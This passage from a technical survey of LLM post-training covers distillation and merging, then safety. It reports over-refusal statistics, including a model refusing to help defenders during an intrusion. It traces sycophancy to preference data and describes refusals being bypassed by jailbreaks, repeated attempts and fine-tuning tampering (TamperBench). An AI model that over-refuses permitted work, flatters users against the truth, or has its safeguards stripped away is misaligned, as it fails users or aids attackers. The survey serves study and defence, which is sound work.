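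NVIDIA tried the same idea for Nemotron 3 Ultra and got no improvement. Matching the full distribution, or only its most likely tokens, did consistently worse than the single-token estimate on some agent benchmarks. NVIDIA suspects that a teacher's probabilities are unreliable when the student has written something unfamiliar to the teacher, and that matching all of them magnifies the error. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a compromise for four teachers that uses forward KL on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups all the others into one category. When Xing and colleagues used forward KL on the top tokens without such a category, the student's average score fell from 41.3 to 1.4. Nobody has yet compared all these choices on one large model.

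*DeepSeek-V4* states that distillation avoids the performance losses common with weight merging and mixed reinforcement learning, but its description of the method includes no experiment that combines the same specialists by either alternative. V4 is also larger than V3.2 and has a new base model, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of distillation.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra's two rounds

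NVIDIA published more detail about Nemotron 3 Ultra. The company started with a student that had already been through RLVR, and it trained more than ten teachers. After the first round of distillation, it trained new teachers from the improved student, kept some of the old ones and distilled again. The last column of the table is the student's total gain as a share of the teacher's original lead. For BrowseComp, this is (44.4 − 31.0) / (51.0 − 31.0) = 67%.

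| Benchmark | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| GDPval (office work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| OmniScience (avoiding invented facts) | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80% |
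| IFBench (precise instructions) | 78.4 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 72% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

Across all eleven benchmarks NVIDIA reports, the first round added 8.1 points on average and the second added 1.2. On Terminal-Bench, the student scored higher than its teacher, mainly on data-science tasks. NVIDIA thinks the student may have learned useful behaviours from the office-work teacher.

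The weak result on Humanity's Last Exam shows a limit of the method. The reasoning teacher was trained on a large set of solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Pro that the student never saw. A teacher can only grade what the student writes, so it has nothing to reinforce if the student almost never produces the right line of reasoning. Xiaomi's poor result with an SFT-trained search teacher fits this explanation.

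NVIDIA's partial remedy was a warm-up, a short round of SFT on the teachers' training data before distillation. The student scored 46.7 on GDPval (office work) and 44.4 on BrowseComp (web research) with the warm-up, compared with 35.3 and 33.0 without it. Distillation alone closed only 31% and 10% of the two gaps. The warm-up made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam. NVIDIA gives no scores for the student after the warm-up but before distillation, so the published figures cannot separate the effects of the two stages. Much of the gain on GDPval and BrowseComp may come from ordinary SFT on the teachers' data.

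They also don't show whether distillation beats more of the same RLVR, because NVIDIA did not continue the mixed run for comparison. Distillation did use fewer answers per prompt, one compared with 16 in Ultra's RLVR, and NVIDIA found that distilling with more did not help.

### How much of the preference training survives

These recipes apply preference training to a specialist model. For tasks that a program cannot check, DeepSeek used a generative reward model with rubrics, and the model being trained acted as its own judge. NVIDIA trained Ultra's chat teacher with several rounds of RLHF. The student is not trained against the reward model during distillation, so it cannot exploit it directly, but it can learn any exploits the teacher has already picked up.

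There are few measurements of how much chat quality transfers from teacher to student. NVIDIA's eleven benchmarks for Ultra include no test of chat preference. The closest is Multi-Challenge, which tests long conversations. The student scored 63.8 on it and the teacher scored 63.3.

NVIDIA distilled specialist teachers into Nemotron 3.5 Super in two stages because some benchmarks peaked within a few updates and then declined. Stage 1 ran for 30 updates and concentrated on skills that improve quickly. In this stage, the alignment teacher, trained mainly with RLHF, handled 20% of the prompts, compared with 35% for the agent teacher and 25% for the reasoning teacher. Chat and vision improved more slowly, so stage 2 gave them another 40 updates and raised the alignment teacher's share to 30%.

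NVIDIA retired the agent and reasoning teachers in stage 2. To stop the student from forgetting what it had learned from them, it sent their prompts to a frozen copy of the stage 1 model. This self-anchor has no effect while the student still matches it and pulls the student back when it drifts. Xiaomi used a similar anchor for its later model MiMo-V2.5, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*. NVIDIA also softened the teachers in stage 2 by mixing each one with the student:

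target = 0.2 · π_T + 0.8 · π_S

However unlikely the teacher considers a token, its advantage can then never fall below log 0.8, or about −0.22.

NVIDIA gives chat scores for the finished model but not for the alignment teacher or the student before distillation, so readers cannot calculate how much of the teacher's chat quality the student kept. The need for a separate stage suggests that chat transfers less easily than mathematics or tool use. Among these models, only MiMo-V2-Flash has direct before-and-after figures for chat. Its Arena-Hard results are mixed, and none of the teachers involved was better at chat than the student.

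### Merging the weights

Merging combines models by arithmetic on their weights, without any further training. If two specialists started from the same model, with weights θ₀, a developer can add a share of each one's changes:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀)

A single weight might be 0.50 in the starting model, 0.60 in a mathematics specialist and 0.46 in a chat specialist. With both λ at 0.5, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.53. Less than a third of the change from mathematics training remains, and the weight has moved in the opposite direction from its change in chat training. Such conflicts matter less when training changed mostly different weights in each specialist.

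A merge needs no prompts, teachers or generated answers, so a developer can try many values of λ and only has to test the results. But merging combines weights without measuring how the merged model behaves, and it works only for models that have the same architecture and, in practice, were trained from the same starting model. Distillation can use a teacher of a different size from the student, provided the two share a vocabulary.

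Merging is safest between models that are already close. NVIDIA merged checkpoints from a single run during Ultra's pretraining by averaging them, and chose one such average as the base for the next phase. Xiaomi and DeepSeek both say that merging specialists tends to sacrifice some ability, but neither gives figures.

### Snowball

Marin's Snowball, released in October 2026, is a fully open model whose post-training included merging specialist models. It has 67 billion parameters and uses about 2 billion for each token. Feuer describes more than 100 post-trained versions, 14 of which lead to the released model. Fifteen links connect these 14 versions, and each link represents SFT, RLVR, final-token preference optimisation (FTPO) or merging. Without merging, 14 versions would need only 13 links, so the other two presumably come from branches that split and later rejoined.

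FTPO is a narrow kind of preference training. *Antislop*, the paper that introduced it, uses it to remove phrases that language models repeat too often. *Antislop* (2025) builds each example from a text that stops just before the model would write an overused word. The word's token r is the rejected one, and a set of sensible alternatives are the chosen ones. For each alternative c, the loss is:

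log( 1 + e^(m − Δ) )

Δ is the model's raw score for c minus its raw score for r, and m is the target margin. With m at 2, the loss is 3.05 if the overused token is ahead by 1, 0.69 if the alternative is ahead by 2, and 0.05 if the alternative is ahead by 5. The method takes a weighted average over the alternatives, so one example can raise several of them, whereas DPO on such data raises only one chosen token per example. Two more terms keep the scores near those of the reference model. They let r and its alternatives move further than the rest of the vocabulary, which should limit damage to other skills.

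Most of the checkpoints on the way to Snowball got worse on at least some benchmarks, according to Feuer, whose summary names neither the checkpoints nor the benchmarks. Marin still counts each generation as an improvement because it judges versions by how often they beat one another across all the tests. A version that gains on seven tests and loses on three can become the parent of the next. Merging did not remove this see-saw effect, which Marin recorded openly.

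The final model's average rank among its peers was 8.13, compared with 8.93 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS (lower is better). This does not show that either model is better, because ranks would have to differ by 4.14 to be statistically distinguishable. Feuer does not report how much the merges contributed compared with the other three techniques.

### Specialists without on-policy distillation

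Other developers get strong results without MOPD. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with a trillion parameters that uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft trained three specialists with reinforcement learning: one for science and mathematics, one for coding agents, and one for helpfulness and safety. According to the notes on Interconnects, Microsoft combined them by SFT on the specialists' reasoning and answers, followed by a final run of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used a similar method for R1 and V3.2.

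Microsoft AI refused to train on outputs from other companies' models, arguing that abilities copied this way are harder to steer and build on, but it did not object to using outputs from its own specialists. SFT on the specialists' stored answers is simpler to run because the teachers don't have to be loaded during the student's training. The final reinforcement learning run then trains the student on its own answers, which SFT alone does not.

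MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair. Nemotron 3.5 Super and Nemotron 3 Ultra, which both used MOPD, scored 51.8% and 49.7%. The models differ in size and training data, and the companies ran the tests separately, so the scores do not establish which method is better, but they do show that on-policy distillation is not essential for this level of performance. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 is another counter-example. Moonshot trained it on text and images in one joint reinforcement learning run and does not mention MOPD.

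### Measured gains and organisational convenience

Experiments show that MOPD improves a student that has already been through SFT or RLVR, often to near its teachers' level, and most reliably when student and teacher share their earlier training. There is much less evidence that it beats other ways of using the same specialists, and most of it comes from Xiaomi's comparison on mathematics and code.

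The organisational case is easier to make because a company can assign each specialist to a separate team, have the teams work in parallel and replace one teacher without redoing the others. In their Interconnects conversation, Timbers and Lambert both see this as a major attraction, since a growing laboratory can add people without having them all adjust the same training run. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that someone still has to decide which teacher handles each prompt, how much weight that teacher gets and what happens when teachers disagree.

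Parallel work also caused the mismatch that NVIDIA had to repair with its warm-up, because its teams had trained several teachers on SFT data the student had never seen. NVIDIA suggests that giving all of them the same SFT stage first might avoid the problem, but it did not have time to test this. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, it started the student and most of the teachers from the same RLVR checkpoint.

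A small project has less to gain from dividing the work among specialist models. If it already has two or three checkpoints with different strengths, it can try merging them first, since a failed merge wastes only the evaluation run. On-policy distillation is more attractive when the project has one clearly better teacher that shares the student's vocabulary, and Xing and colleagues' results suggest that this method can help even a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

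## Effects on refusal, sycophancy and other safety behaviour

Preference training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests by making the refusal the chosen answer. It can also change a model's behaviour by accident, because answers that differ in quality usually differ in other ways too. Olmo 3 shows both effects.

### Teaching refusals with preference pairs

A safety dataset needs at least harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar. For a harmful request, such as how to break into a neighbour's house, the chosen answer declines and the rejected one helps. For a harmless request, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", the chosen answer helps and the rejected one declines. Without the harmless requests, every pair that mentions killing would reward a refusal, and the model could lower its loss by refusing whenever the word appeared. Borderline requests are harder to label.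 The chosen answer might explain how a poison works but leave out the dose, and how much to leave out is a policy decision.

Ai2 took its safety prompts for Olmo 3 from three public collections: CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. WildJailbreak contains harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and disguised versions. These collections supplied about 4% of the SFT examples for the 7B Think model and 6% of its preference pairs. For the Instruct models the shares were about 5% and 10%. The reinforcement learning data had no safety category.

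Delta learning always labels the stronger model's answer as preferred, even when it is less safe. If Qwen3-32B answers a borderline request and Qwen3-0.6B refuses it, training on the pair pushes the new model towards complying.

Some open projects deliberately leave safety out, as NVIDIA did with HelpSteer3-Preference. When Hugging Face trained Zephyr β in 2023, it removed built-in safety behaviour from its datasets because doing so raised the model's chat score. The company warned that the model was likely to produce problematic text when asked to.

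### Separate safety rewards and written principles

In reinforcement learning, a single reward model has to weigh helpfulness against harm in one number. Meta used two reward models for Llama 2, an open-weight family from 2023, and combined them with a simple rule:

R = R_safety, if the prompt is marked as risky or R_safety < 0.15

R = R_helpful, otherwise

R_safety runs from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). An answer about sharpening kitchen knives with a safety score of 0.9 is rewarded only for helpfulness. An answer with a safety score of 0.05 gets a reward of 0.05, however helpful it is. DeepSeek also trained a separate safety reward model for R1 on answers labelled individually as safe or unsafe. Unlike the helpfulness reward, it scored the reasoning as well as the final answer.

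Developers can also write down their policy and have a language model apply it. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 as constitutional AI. The model answers a harmful prompt, criticises its own answer against a principle such as "do not help with crimes", and rewrites it. Developers first use SFT to train the model on the rewritten answers. An AI judge then compares pairs of new answers against the principles, and its choices replace human labels in RLHF.

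Hugging Face adapted the method to Mistral's open 7B model in 2024. It skipped the judge and used DPO, with the rewritten answer as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. This is inexpensive, and anyone can read and change the principles. The result still depends on how well the model detects harm, since a model that doesn't detect a problem in its first answer is unlikely to correct it. The rubrics that Moonshot and NVIDIA use as rewards work in a similar way, although most of those they describe concern helpfulness and style.

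### Over-refusal

Meta trained versions of Llama 2 on a fixed amount of helpfulness data and increasing amounts of safety data. As the safety data increased, wrongful refusals rose from 15% to 27% on 210 harmless prompts written to look risky, but stayed at or below 0.05% on ordinary requests. Averaging over everyday use would therefore have missed almost all of the problem.

Outside researchers found more over-refusal with XSTest, which has 250 harmless questions of this kind. Llama 2's 70B chat model refused 38% of them outright with Meta's default system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) and 14% without it. Much of the over-refusal therefore came from that prompt, which anyone running the weights could delete.

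Over-refusal can also make people less safe. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a commercial frontier model refused to help Hugging Face defend itself against an intruder. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai). Analysing an attack involves much of the same material as carrying one out, so a model that refuses everything that looks like hacking also refuses people defending against an attack.

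Safety data can also lower benchmark scores. When Ai2 tested SFT mixtures for Olmo 3 Instruct on an older base model, adding safety examples lowered the average of eight benchmarks from 29.0 to 27.0. The score on HumanEval+, a coding test, fell from 23.2 to 14.0. In the equivalent test for the Think model, safety examples raised the average of nine benchmarks from 39.2 to 40.9, with most of the gain in chat. The effect seems to depend on what else is in the mixture.

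### Olmo 3's safety scores after each stage

Ai2 scored every Olmo 3 model on a set of safety tests after each stage of post-training. Higher is better.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| 32B Think | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 after 750 steps, 83.6 after 2,300 |
| 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

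No training stage reliably improved or harmed safety. DPO slightly raised three of the four safety scores and lowered the other by 3.2 points. Reinforcement learning also raised three, but lowered a different one. The changes of half a point are probably too small to mean anything.

DPO rewards whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones, and reinforcement learning rewards whatever the verifier or judge scores highly. Neither method inherently favours caution. If safety is a small part of the data, safety scores can rise or fall as a side effect of training for something else.

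It is unclear why the 32B Instruct model's score fell. Qwen3-32B, which wrote about half of the chosen answers, scores only 81.6 on these tests when it answers without reasoning, so the pairs might have pulled the 32B Instruct model down from 92.1 towards its teacher's score. But the 7B Instruct model started at 89.5, trained on the same kind of pairs, and did not fall. DPO depends on the gap between the teachers, which can't be calculated here because Ai2 gives no safety score for Qwen3-0.6B.

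The biggest change came from SFT. Ai2 built the 7B Instruct model by giving the Think model's SFT checkpoint a second round of SFT on short answers, which raised its safety score from 65.8 to 89.5. DeepSeek-R1 had written the answers to the safety prompts used in the Think model's first round. A 32B model distilled from R1 scores 63.6 on the same tests, close to Olmo's 64.8, so the Think models may have learned their weaker refusals from R1.

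The jump from 68.8 to 83.6 is harder to explain, because the extra 1,550 steps reused the same reinforcement learning data. That data may have included some safety prompts, since part of the chat data came from Tülu 3's SFT set, which contains them. Anyone who tested the model only after 750 steps would have greatly underestimated the effect of this stage.

A single score also mixes two kinds of error: answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Suppose a test has equal numbers of each kind of request. A model that refuses 98% of the harmful requests and answers 80% of the harmless ones scores 89%, and so does a model that refuses 80% of the harmful requests and answers 98% of the harmless ones. The second model would help far more people do harm, though the first would annoy its users by refusing a fifth of their harmless requests.

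### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced one form of it to Olmo 3's preference pairs.

Blank and colleagues measure sycophancy with a two-turn test. A user asks a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the model answers correctly. The user then objects with one of 11 replies, which range from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The model must answer again with a single letter. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switches to a wrong answer. All 49 models in the study had answered the 1,000 questions correctly, so differences in knowledge do not affect the comparison.

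The table also gives results for six further replies, in which the user names a particular wrong answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | User only objects | User names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct after SFT | 12.5 | 97.5 |
| After DPO | 31.6 | 96.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 33.0 | 94.5 |
| DPO on the judged pairs only | 21.1 | 97.0 |
| DPO on the delta-learning pairs only | 38.1 | 98.7 |
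| DPO on the same pairs with labels reversed | 0.6 | 81.7 |
| SFT on the chosen answers only | 21.3 | 98.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 11.4 | 71.4 |
| After DPO | 7.0 | 61.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 5.3 | 65.7 |

DPO raised Olmo's rate from about 12% to 32%, and it stayed there after reinforcement learning. Most of the increase came from the delta-learning pairs generated by Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels on those pairs, the rate fell to 0.6%.

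Reversing the labels trains the model to imitate the weaker teacher, so it does not solve the problem. With reversed labels, accuracy on the full MMLU test fell to 39%, compared with 58% with the original labels, partly because the model often failed to give a readable answer.

The right-hand column shows that Olmo already gave way in 97.5% of cases after SFT when the user named a wrong answer. The model was therefore sycophantic before DPO, which made it more likely to give way to a bare objection as well.

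### Why the teachers' own sycophancy matters

In the same test, Qwen3-32B gave way 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6% of the time. The Olmo model trained on their answers gave way 38.1% of the time, so imitation alone cannot explain the result.

The Bradley–Terry formula suggests why. In a delta-learning dataset, the label on a pair records only which teacher wrote which answer. Let p_C(y) be the probability that the chosen teacher writes answer y, and p_R(y) the same for the rejected teacher. Given two answers, A and B, the log-odds that the chosen teacher wrote A and the rejected teacher wrote B, and not the other way round, are:

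log( p_C(A) / p_R(A) ) − log( p_C(B) / p_R(B) )

Bradley–Terry sets the log-odds that A beats B equal to r(A) − r(B). The reward that best explains the labels is therefore:

r(y) = log( p_C(y) / p_R(y) )

An answer earns reward for any feature that makes it more typical of the chosen teacher than of the rejected one. For a behaviour that the teachers show at rates s_C and s_R, Blank and colleagues approximate this reward by ln( s_C / s_R ), which is about 3.1 for the two Qwen models. The approximation is loose because the training data contain almost no examples of either teacher facing an objection.

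To test the prediction, they trained 15 more models on answers from different pairs of teachers within the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. The log-ratio accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students' sycophancy (R² = 0.76). The table shows sycophancy rates (%) for some of the pairs. The student started at 12.5% each time.

| Chosen teacher | Rejected teacher | Chosen teacher's rate | Rejected teacher's rate | Student's rate |
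|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6 | 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9 | 24.2 | 22.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 17.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 6.6 |

The OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B teachers were much more sycophantic than Qwen3-32B but produced less sycophantic students. This fits the idea that the gap in sycophancy between teachers matters more than how sycophantic they are.

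In most of the pairs, though, the more sycophantic teacher was also larger and more capable, so something else about capable models could be responsible. In the model families in the last four rows, the larger model is less sycophantic, which separates the two explanations. With OLMo 2, the student became more sycophantic when the more sycophantic teacher wrote the chosen answers, as Blank and colleagues would predict. With Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B, the opposite happened. Those two teachers differ only slightly in sycophancy, so this result is weak evidence against the theory, but sycophancy is probably not the only trait involved.

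### Other objectives and the failure of filtering

Other preference objectives have a similar effect. Blank and colleagues trained Olmo's SFT model on the full preference dataset with each of six alternatives to DPO. The rates were 32.4% for APO-Zero, 33.6% for KTO, 39.2% for SimPO, 42.4% for IPO, 44.1% for ORPO and 44.5% for APO-Down. The figures for IPO and APO-Down are less reliable because those models often failed to give a readable answer in the second turn. SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so much but not all of that increase comes from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers.

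On the surface, the preference data that Blank and colleagues examined discourage sycophancy, so a developer may struggle to find offending pairs to delete. They searched roughly 260,000 pairs for examples in which a user disputes a fact and found 11, none of which rewarded giving in. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how strongly each answer endorsed the user's opinion, and it found agreement in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, that answer was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time.

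The next filter used the model's internal activations. It measures how these changed between the SFT and DPO models on the test questions, then removes the training pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differ in the most similar direction. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs this way had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour, but here removing 60,000 had no effect. Another method selects the pairs most likely to encourage giving in. Training on the 25,000 pairs it picked raised sycophancy by less than three points compared with training on 25,000 random pairs.

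The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. The rate was 14.3% with 10,000 random delta-learning pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. Since 75,000 pairs were enough to match Olmo's released DPO model, a developer could delete most of the dataset and still have the problem. Using much less data would help, but would also lose some of the capability gains that Ai2 built the pairs to produce.

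Preference training does not always have this effect. DPO on Tülu 3's original judged pairs lowered sycophancy from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the same prompts and starting model but had the two Qwen models write the answers, sycophancy rose to 27.0% instead, so the source of the answers must be responsible for the difference.

They recommend choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, or using a judge and a large pool of models. The second option reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since Olmo's judged pairs still raised the rate to 21.1%. The evidence covers only students of 7 and 8 billion parameters and a single test, in which the model cannot explain itself. Even so, a developer can run two teachers through a two-turn test before generating 125,000 pairs, and the test takes little compute by comparison.

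### What released models refuse

In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how far the model would help with cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or carry out offensive operations. On a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, and all 32 in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so these results overstate the danger to a well-protected company.

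Two evaluations of GLM-5.2 appear to conflict. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks. These included offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

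The wording of the tasks probably explains the difference. Each of CAISI's 30 requests had an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-development tasks without that framing, the model never refused, in sessions of up to 300 turns. It had apparently learned to recognise stated bad intentions, which an attacker can leave out of a prompt. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than American ones.

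UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some cyber tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but testers got past these refusals by repeating the task a few times. A person running the weights at home can make as many attempts as they like. If a model refuses 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, ten attempts get at least one answer 89% of the time.

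### A more cautious release

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that outside security partners took part in the testing. Zhipu then released the weights under the MIT licence. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said this was the first time to their knowledge that a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay.

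*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the third is part of the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in most of their simulated attacks. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and sells closed models, but their result is consistent with what CAISI found with GLM-5.2. The delay gave defenders two weeks to prepare, but it does not seem to have produced refusals that withstand attempts to bypass them.

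### Limits of the method and choices by developers

Part of the gap between open and closed models comes from filters outside the model rather than from preference training. In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' filters switched on, as the public would use them, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights without such filters. Claude's refusals in the SaferAI test may also be partly due to outside filters.

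Any training that puts safety into the weights also fails to distinguish between a hospital's security team and a criminal who ask for the same exploit in the same words, because a reward model given only the text must score both answers alike. A company that hosts its model can check who is asking and give approved defenders more freedom. The developer of an open-weight model has to choose one response for everybody, so stricter training would have made GLM-5.2 less useful to Hugging Face during the attack.

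Developers still have considerable choice over safety behaviour. Ai2's Instruct models score close to 90 on its safety tests, although the prompts used for safety training were public and made up a small share of the data, so basic refusals do not require a large budget. GLM-5.2's refusals of openly malicious requests suggest that Zhipu could train this behaviour too. Outsiders cannot tell whether Zhipu decided not to cover exploit development, or tried and found that the refusals did not carry over to long tasks. The Next Web notes that Zhipu published no safety framework for the model. By contrast, Ai2 released Olmo 3's checkpoints and preference data, which allowed Blank and colleagues to trace most of the model's rise in sycophancy to the DPO stage and its delta-learning pairs, though not to particular examples.

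## Whether safety training survives modification of the weights

Monitoring, filters and account limits protect a hosted model, but the only safeguards certain to come with a downloaded model are those trained into its weights. Developers sometimes release filters alongside an open model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes these as useful against accidents and unskilled misuse, but anyone running the model can leave them out. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but users can change them with further training.

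### Why refusals are fragile

Preference training changes how a model responds more than what it knows. A preference pair about a dangerous chemical teaches the model to decline, and the KL penalty discourages larger changes, so most of what the base model learned about the chemical stays in the weights. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the parameters. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its pretraining, which used far more data.

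Fine-tuning on harmless data can still weaken a model's refusals. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 1% of ordinary ones, and a company fine-tunes it on customer-service examples in which every response helps the user. If this lowers the log-odds of a refusal by 4 for every prompt, the model now refuses only 64% of harmful requests. Its refusal rate on ordinary requests falls from 1% to 0.02%, which nobody would notice. Real training doesn't affect every prompt equally, but a company could lose much of a model's protection this way without noticing in everyday use.

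*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct only on school mathematics substantially reduced their safety, though less than training on harmful examples did. The paper's own fine-tuning method preserved refusals much better. This helps a company that wants to keep them, but a developer cannot make anyone else use the method.

Models seem to keep their ability to recognise harm even when fine-tuning weakens their refusals. According to *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), a simple classifier can still detect harmfulness from the model's internal states. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns this recognition into a refusal, whether the model learned that mechanism through SFT or DPO.

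### The study of 21 models

Researchers used to test the durability of safeguards in such different ways that nobody could compare the results. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI, tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Some used harmful training data, some used harmless data to imitate accidental tampering, and one altered the model's internal states while it ran. For each combination of model and method, the team tried 40 settings and reported the most harmful result.

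They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which grades answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. They counted a tampered model only if its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than a tenth. Without this condition, a broken model that agrees to everything could look dangerous. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59% to 18% in one such case.

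Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one method. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, to an average of 0.35 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Because the researchers picked the worst of 40 settings, that figure probably overstates what a typical company would cause by accident.

Comparing the study's base models with their post-trained versions after tampering gives a rough idea of how much durable protection post-training adds. It added a little for Qwen3-4B, whose average score after malicious tampering was 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the base model, and whose worst score was 0.85, compared with 0.89. The post-trained Llama 3 models usually ended up slightly more harmful than their base models, apparently because they refused about as often but wrote better answers when they complied.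 Mistral 7B Instruct already scored 0.64 before any tampering, so it had little protection to lose.

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models it covers as among the most popular, but all have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and five are variants of Llama 3 8B Instruct with added defences. In smaller trials, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. The study did not cover the largest open models of 2026, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

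### Tamper-resistant training

Developers can try to make refusals harder to remove. TAR, one of the best-known methods, simulates tampering during safety training and rewards the model for staying safe afterwards. CRL instead pushes the model's internal states for harmful and harmless material further apart. Hossain and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that the methods' inventors had published.

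| Version of Llama 3 8B Instruct | MMLU-Pro before tampering | Harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning | Worst harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| CRL | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| TAR | 0.18 | – | 0.76 |

CRL gave some protection against accidents but almost none against deliberate tampering. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 but made the model much less capable. The model lost 27 points on MMLU-Pro, about 8 from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

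Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves. Four of these left the average harmfulness of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B within 0.04 of that of the undefended versions. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 0.07–0.09, no better than guessing, and the models still gave harmful answers after tampering.

Some of these methods work against the weaker threats their inventors had in mind. When the tampering was brief and only 2% of the training data were harmful, a tuned version of the defence Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength tampering, both of the defences the researchers tuned left scores of at least 0.82. A claim that a model is tamper-resistant therefore means little without a description of the tampering it resisted. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found inventors often report resistance to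 thousands of training steps, while independent testers find that the best methods last only several hundred.

### Training against internal probes

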